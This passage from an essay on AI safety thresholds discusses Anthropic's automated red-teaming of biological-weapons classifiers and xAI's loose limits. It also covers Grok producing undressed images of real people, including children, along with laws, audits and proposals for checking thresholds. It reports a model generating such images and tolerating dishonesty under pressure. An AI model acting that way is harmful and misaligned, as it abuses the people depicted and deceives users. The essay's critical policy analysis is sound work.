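In May 2025 Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty to stress-test the safeguards it was preparing under its ASL-3 standard, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Participants in its current programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement, according to its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. There is good reason to keep attacks on biological-weapons safeguards secret, but the secrecy also means that outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the results.

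In February 2026 Anthropic set a target for its own red team. By January 2027, it aimed to have an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers that was at least as effective as all its bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording, which said success would be judged by a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties.

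On 19 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the target nearly three months early. It had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with bounties held between April and September. The system and the bounty participants had attacked three generations of biological-weapons classifiers using the same eight questions, giving 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human entry in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

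Because Anthropic published its target and test in advance, readers can compare the result with what it promised. The original target covered both chemical and biological weapons, but the announced comparison covers only biological ones. Using the best human entry for each question to represent the crowd sets a demanding standard, but it ignores the variety of what the crowd found, which a developer needs when repairing its classifiers. The phrase "more substantial" left a lot to Anthropic's judgment. The announcement doesn't explain how the company scored the entries or how much the automated system knew about the classifiers. Anthropic has promised a longer account.

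A generous reading of a vague phrase still can't easily explain a margin of 23 to 0 with one tie, so the automated system is very probably better than the bounty participants at these eight questions.

However, the target sets a standard only for the attackers, so Anthropic could meet it whether the classifiers were getting better or worse. The result may even reflect badly on the classifiers, since a program can now do in two days what used to take skilled people weeks. The main benefit is that if the automated system finds no way past the classifiers, that will be stronger evidence of safety than the same result from weaker testers. Anthropic would still need a threshold for how long a classifier must withstand attack, and it writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

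### Grok and the limits xAI had set

xAI had published numerical limits before its chatbot Grok caused one of the worst AI scandals so far. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could have Grok alter photos of real people. A picture and a few words were enough to undress a child, writes Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Citing research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle puts the number of child sexual abuse images that users made and spread on X at 23,000 or more. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, the people in the pictures also included women, celebrities and politicians, and users worked from ordinary photos posted online.

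In August, xAI (2025) issued a risk management framework that covered two risks, malicious use and loss of control, and promised quantitative thresholds. The critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes two of them. A system could be deployed only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" and was dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. The critique calls these thresholds nearly meaningless and notes that xAI did not disclose whether it had met the misuse threshold. In a new framework dated 31 December, xAI (2025) kept the same two risks and again promised quantitative thresholds.

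Undressing a child in a photo is obviously malicious use, but xAI's limit of 1 in 20 may not have applied to it, depending on which requests xAI counted as restricted and whether its tests included photos. Either the policy left out the harm that mattered, or its limit was far too loose, because a system that answered 1 in 20 such requests would produce 23,000 images from 460,000 requests. The pharmacy chain avoided setting too loose a limit by deriving its rate from the harm it could tolerate.

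The honesty limit is hard to defend because a model could lie in 49 of 100 test cases and still pass. A company can meet a threshold like this without making its system any safer.

In its June 2026 framework, xAI (2026) writes that it is "difficult to comprehensively anticipate" what the public will do with a model, and people who favour exploring first would agree. But the use of Grok to undress people in images was a harm that could have been identified without exploration. McGregor and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the research company Graphika whose title already described AI undressing as a "scaled and monetized" business. AILuminate, the published list of hazards that the pharmacy found too general, has a category for child sexual exploitation. The June framework particularly emphasises malicious use and jailbreaks, but users didn't need a jailbreak to get Grok to undress people.

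The only defensible rate for images of child abuse is zero, which no finite test can demonstrate. A policy for such a harm therefore has to specify what the company will do after the first confirmed case, such as switching off photo editing within the hour. The pharmacy chain should also add new features to its policy's triggers for revision. They are not listed now, so if the chain let customers upload photos of rashes, its testers would attack the new version using the old list of harms.

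The consequences for xAI came from outside the company. In June 2026, *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that explicit AI-generated images were still on the platform. In July, the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, according to *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) was still issuing updates on its investigation, and in early December an EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect.

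### How far the cases can be compared

The table shows how each case defined failure and whether anyone had set a limit.

| Case | What counted as a failure | Limit set in advance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, tested by Cisco | A harmful prompt for which the program found a jailbreak | None |
| DeepSeek R1-0528, tested by CAISI | Answering a malicious request or obeying an attacker | None, only a comparison with American models |
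| OLMo at DEF CON | Behaviour outside the documented purpose | None, so the panel decided what was systematic |
| ARIA pilot | Harmful food advice, travel errors or spoilers | None |
| Anthropic's automated red team | Finding less than the bounty participants did | At least match them overall |
| Grok under xAI's August 2025 framework | Answering a restricted query | Fewer than 1 in 20 |

Only xAI had set an absolute limit on how often its system could fail, and its system caused the most harm. This shows that a written numerical limit does not always make a system safer. A limit helps only if it covers the harm people later suffer and the company could defend the number to those people.

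The cases can't show whether thresholds reduce harm on average, because they are not a controlled comparison. The systems, testers, harms and years all differ. So do the companies' attitudes to safety, which may have affected both the quality of their policies and what happened later. Grok was also available to everyone on a large social network, whereas the attacks on OLMo took place in a conference hall. The cases are not a fair sample either, because the public hears mostly about the limits that failed, and a company whose limit stopped a dangerous launch may never mention it.

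## Who should set thresholds, and who should check them

xAI chose its own limit of 1 in 20, tested its own system against it and did not disclose whether the system had passed. The pharmacy chain chose its own limit too. The chief pharmacist may have good reasons for tolerating one dangerous answer in five months, but nobody asked the parents whose children might take the wrong dose. People who agree that a threshold should come before the testing can still disagree about whether the company under test may choose it.

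### Developers, regulators, standards bodies and the public

Developers know their systems best. They see test results first and know which safeguards they could build in time. They can also correct a bad threshold quickly. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI, in June 2025, but the act takes effect only on 1 January 2027, after two rounds of signing and amendment (described by the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Any threshold in the original bill would have been a year and a half old when it first applied. But a company can also quickly loosen a threshold it is about to miss.

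Regulators have more legitimacy than companies to set thresholds. A threshold determines how much risk some people may impose on others, and Koessler and colleagues argue that this is more properly a regulator's decision. Regulators also lose no sales when a model fails, but they depend on developers for much of what they know about the models.

Standards bodies have experience getting competitors to agree on definitions and test methods, but they have no special authority over how much harm is tolerable, which Guide 51 bases on the values of society. The people exposed to a risk have the most direct interest in where that limit is set, although they often lack the technical knowledge to judge a test.

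These claims conflict less than they seem to, because a threshold combines several decisions. The pharmacy's limit of 1 in 10,000 came from dividing the tolerated 0.2 dangerous answers a month by the expected 2,000 hostile attempts. Parents can discuss how many dangerous answers to tolerate without knowing how a language model works. Only the pharmacy chain can forecast the number of attempts, because it has the logs. A standards body could define what counts as one attempt, and a regulator could apply the same tolerance to every pharmacy. These decisions are harder to separate for a frontier model, because nobody can tell the public how likely a catastrophe is under each proposed limit.

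### The OECD and Oxford survey

In autumn 2024, researchers from the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI asked experts who should set and check thresholds (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). Of the 379 people they invited, 166 took part. Participants could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for some of the statements on this topic.

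| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| AI companies should verify whether systems exceed thresholds | 0.79 |
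| Governments and companies should both set thresholds | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds for now, and governments eventually | −1.03 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts clearly opposed leaving thresholds to companies, even temporarily, but they did not want governments to act alone either. They cared about auditors' credentials, and support fell from 1.28 to 0.46 when a statement allowed unaccredited auditors as well as accredited ones. They valued input from academics (1.43) above input from the people most affected (1.04), and both above input from the general public (0.66).

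Participants supported verification more strongly than quantitative thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least semi-quantitative, received an average score of 0.62. The average was zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block deployment, mainly because participants did not trust current estimates of risk.

Schuett and colleagues also held a public consultation, but only 45 people responded, and at least three of them had also taken the expert survey, so it is weak evidence of what the public would tolerate. The experts were not a random sample, since the researchers invited members of an OECD network and a selection of AI researchers. The survey also did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues admit that this may have suggested to participants that they are. Schuett also co-wrote the paper by Koessler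 and colleagues, so neither work is independent support for the other. The survey results show whom these experts would trust but do not establish which arrangement makes systems safer.

### What the rules require

Lawmakers have so far left the choice of thresholds mostly to developers. Under the Seoul commitments, each company decides which risks are intolerable. Anterola and colleagues note that new laws increasingly require the safety frameworks that companies first promised voluntarily. The table shows what the main rules require.

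| Rule | Number | Written policy | Test or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | None set; companies choose their thresholds | A safety framework | No particular test |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable thresholds that the company chooses | A framework that justifies the thresholds | Evidence from evaluations, with no common pass mark |
| California's SB 53 | The size of a catastrophe, but not its acceptable likelihood | A published framework | Published summaries of the company's assessments |
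| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| White House accord (2026) | None | A roadmap for technical controls | An outside auditor |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. According to the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. This definition would exclude the undressed photos that Grok produced and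 a pharmacy's wrong doses.

A risk threshold has the form P(harm of at least size S) ≤ p. The two figures in the laws set S, but the laws leave p open. One developer might accept a 1 in 100 chance of such an incident each year, and another only 1 in a million. Both could publish a framework, follow it and comply, unless a court decided that the word "material" ruled out the 1 in 100 chance.

California's law is more exact about documentation. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as reproduced by Public.Law, requires a large developer to describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, and to comply with its own framework. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. When it releases a new frontier model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how far outside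 evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years.

New York's requirements are similar, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Neither law requires an audit, although earlier drafts of both did. A California Assembly committee would have delayed the requirement until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. New York dropped its requirement from the final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The advocacy group ARI objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and its attorney general's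 suspicions to enforce the law. A company might quietly move a threshold after seeing its results without prompting any of these.

The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring numerical thresholds. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, signatories commit under Measure 4.1 to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. They also commit to explain how the thresholds guide their decisions and why the approach keeps risks acceptable.

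The institute compared company frameworks from 2025 with this measure and found mostly verbal descriptions of capabilities. Only xAI relied mainly on numbers, and its limit of 1 in 20 covered restricted questions about biology and chemistry, so it did not prevent the undressing of people in photos. The institute also notes that xAI's numbers were not tied to any particular threat or safeguard. A threshold can therefore be measurable but lack the justification that the Code also calls for.

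### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on frontier AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that oversees everyone involved. The accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

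In December the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they will have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) reported on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors have no deadline to finish.

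The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before they must have standards for the auditors to check. This may not matter if the auditors wait, but an auditor who starts in early January would have to judge the controls against a standard that is still changing. The hiring deadline also falls three years before the California committee expected to require audits. And an auditor can confirm that a control works as intended without confirming that it is strict enough. For example, a filter built to stop 19 in 20 dangerous requests could pass such an audit even if one in 20 is too many to let through.

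Auditors themselves want stricter rules. Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, asks who will audit the AI auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that a credible audit market also protects careful firms from being undercut by careless ones. Both auditors' firms could profit from such rules, but their concern is reasonable because a company that pays for its own audit can choose a lenient auditor. The experts in the OECD survey also preferred accredited auditors.

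### The charge that developers have weakened safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, object to developers choosing thresholds at all. They draw on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and society should decide which ones to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit comparable to the routine risks of living, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI developers have taken over society's role and justify looser limits by pointing to a race with China.

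They also accuse developers of reversing the steps. Established practice bases a threshold on the risk that society tolerates, then uses a safety case to show that the system meets it. For example, an industrial protection system with the highest safety rating may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Google DeepMind's framework instead described a safety case as a basis for setting a robustness target. A developer that derives the target from its own safety case cannot use that safety case to show that the target was strict enough. Khlaaf and Myers West criticise AI red teaming on similar grounds, because testers who look for harmful outputs without a defined setting cannot show that a system meets a safety requirement.

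Their case is strongest for their main subject, military and other safety-critical systems. If a language model replaces part of a targeting system, limits already exist for the old part, and a developer who ignores them has weakened the standard. A general-purpose chatbot doesn't replace a system with existing limits, so the better criticism is that nobody outside the company agreed to the chatbot's limits.

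One reply, also recorded in the OECD's summary of the Paris meeting, is that limits from older industries do not fit AI. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed moderately supported basing AI risk thresholds on those of other industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82). Even if the old limits don't fit, somebody still has to choose new ones, and the lack of precedent gives developers no special right to do so.

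*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering would exclude some of the field's work. That may be a good reason to keep the field broad, but Khlaaf and Myers West can accept it and still insist on engineering standards when a company claims a particular system is safe.

Other researchers have tried to fix the safety case method. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sketches an argument that a model with safeguards does not raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a threshold. This puts the threshold before the argument, as Khlaaf and Myers West want, but the paper does not settle who chooses the threshold. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) partly agrees with the critics that AI developers have used the literature on safety cases poorly, and calls for the AI and safety case fields to work together more closely.

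Another possible reply is that, since the paper appeared, elected lawmakers in California and New York have debated the matter and chosen to let developers define their own thresholds, so the arrangement now has some democratic approval. But the lawmakers approved only a procedure, and no legislature has voted on what probability of catastrophe is acceptable.

### A common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose a compromise in which every company meets the same minimum threshold, measured in the same way, and may set a stricter one for itself. They argue that a company can now choose a weak or uncheckable trigger and still claim to meet commitments similar to its competitors', which puts pressure on the others to weaken theirs. Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledge part of this problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework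 protects society effectively only if others provide similar protection.

A common minimum is easier to set for some risks than for others. Anterola and colleagues can base one for cyberattacks on their harm estimates, but they have no such basis for biological weapons. They consider AI-driven research the easiest risk to harmonise. Their procedure for it is to measure AI progress, establish its usual rate, and check whether a new model breaks the trend. They write that the resulting minimum covers the language all three major companies already use.

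A minimum also has risks. Companies may treat it as a target, and an error in it would affect all of them. Companies that helped to write it could set it too low. These risks are smaller if the minimum has a revision date and people without a stake in the companies can propose changes. A shared way of measuring risk would be useful even before anyone agreed on a minimum, because outsiders could see which company had accepted more risk.

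### What an auditor would need to see

Anterola and colleagues point out that many companies use private internal tests, which make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. An auditor of the pharmacy assistant would need the current policy, its date and all earlier versions to see whether the limit had changed. The auditor would also need the results of every test round, including abandoned ones, because a chain that reported only its best round could pass by luck. Access to the assistant would let the auditor confirm that the tested version is the one customers use.

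Suppose the chain's judge found no dangerous answer in 30,000 attempts, and the auditor rereads 1,000 of the replies at random and finds none either. By the rule of three, up to 0.3 per cent of the replies could still be dangerous, which is 90 of the 30,000. The limit corresponds to 3 in 30,000, so the spot check is almost no evidence that the assistant meets it.

The auditor would learn more by hiding 100 known dangerous answers among the replies and having the judge score them. If the judge catches all 100, it probably misses no more than about 3 per cent of answers like these. The chain could offset that miss rate with roughly 3 per cent more attempts. The hidden answers must be as hard to recognise as real ones, so the auditor should write them without the chain's help.

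For a frontier model, the auditor would also have to know how hard the company's testers tried to draw out dangerous abilities, and see the evidence the company redacts from its public reports. In its reviews of Anthropic, for example, METR agreed with one of the company's conclusions but found the evidence in the company's report inadequate.

### Whether auditors would reach the same verdict

Giving several auditors the same policy and the same results could settle part of the dispute over who sets thresholds. Researchers could prepare 20 files from past release decisions and alter half of them so that the system clearly breaches the policy. Three audit firms would judge every file independently. The altered files are necessary because firms that approve most files will often agree by chance. Two firms that each approved 90 per cent of files at random would agree on 82 per cent. The firms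 would then judge the same results again under a common minimum standard.

If the audit firms agreed with one another under the companies' own policies and caught the altered files, developers could fairly say that outsiders can check limits that developers set themselves. If the firms agreed only under the common minimum, that would be a strong reason to adopt one. If they disagreed under both, it would be too early to set a deadline for hiring auditors. Having a regulator pay for half of the audits could also show whether firms are more lenient when the company pays.

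Agreement among auditors would not show that a limit is acceptable, because three firms could all correctly confirm that a model met a limit as loose as xAI's on honesty. To test whether self-interest makes limits looser, researchers could give developers and panels of affected people the same estimates of risk and benefit, and ask each to choose a limit without seeing the other's choice. If developers' limits fell within the range the panels chose, letting developers set limits would do little harm. If developers' limits were consistently looser, the public would have good reason to take the decision away from them.
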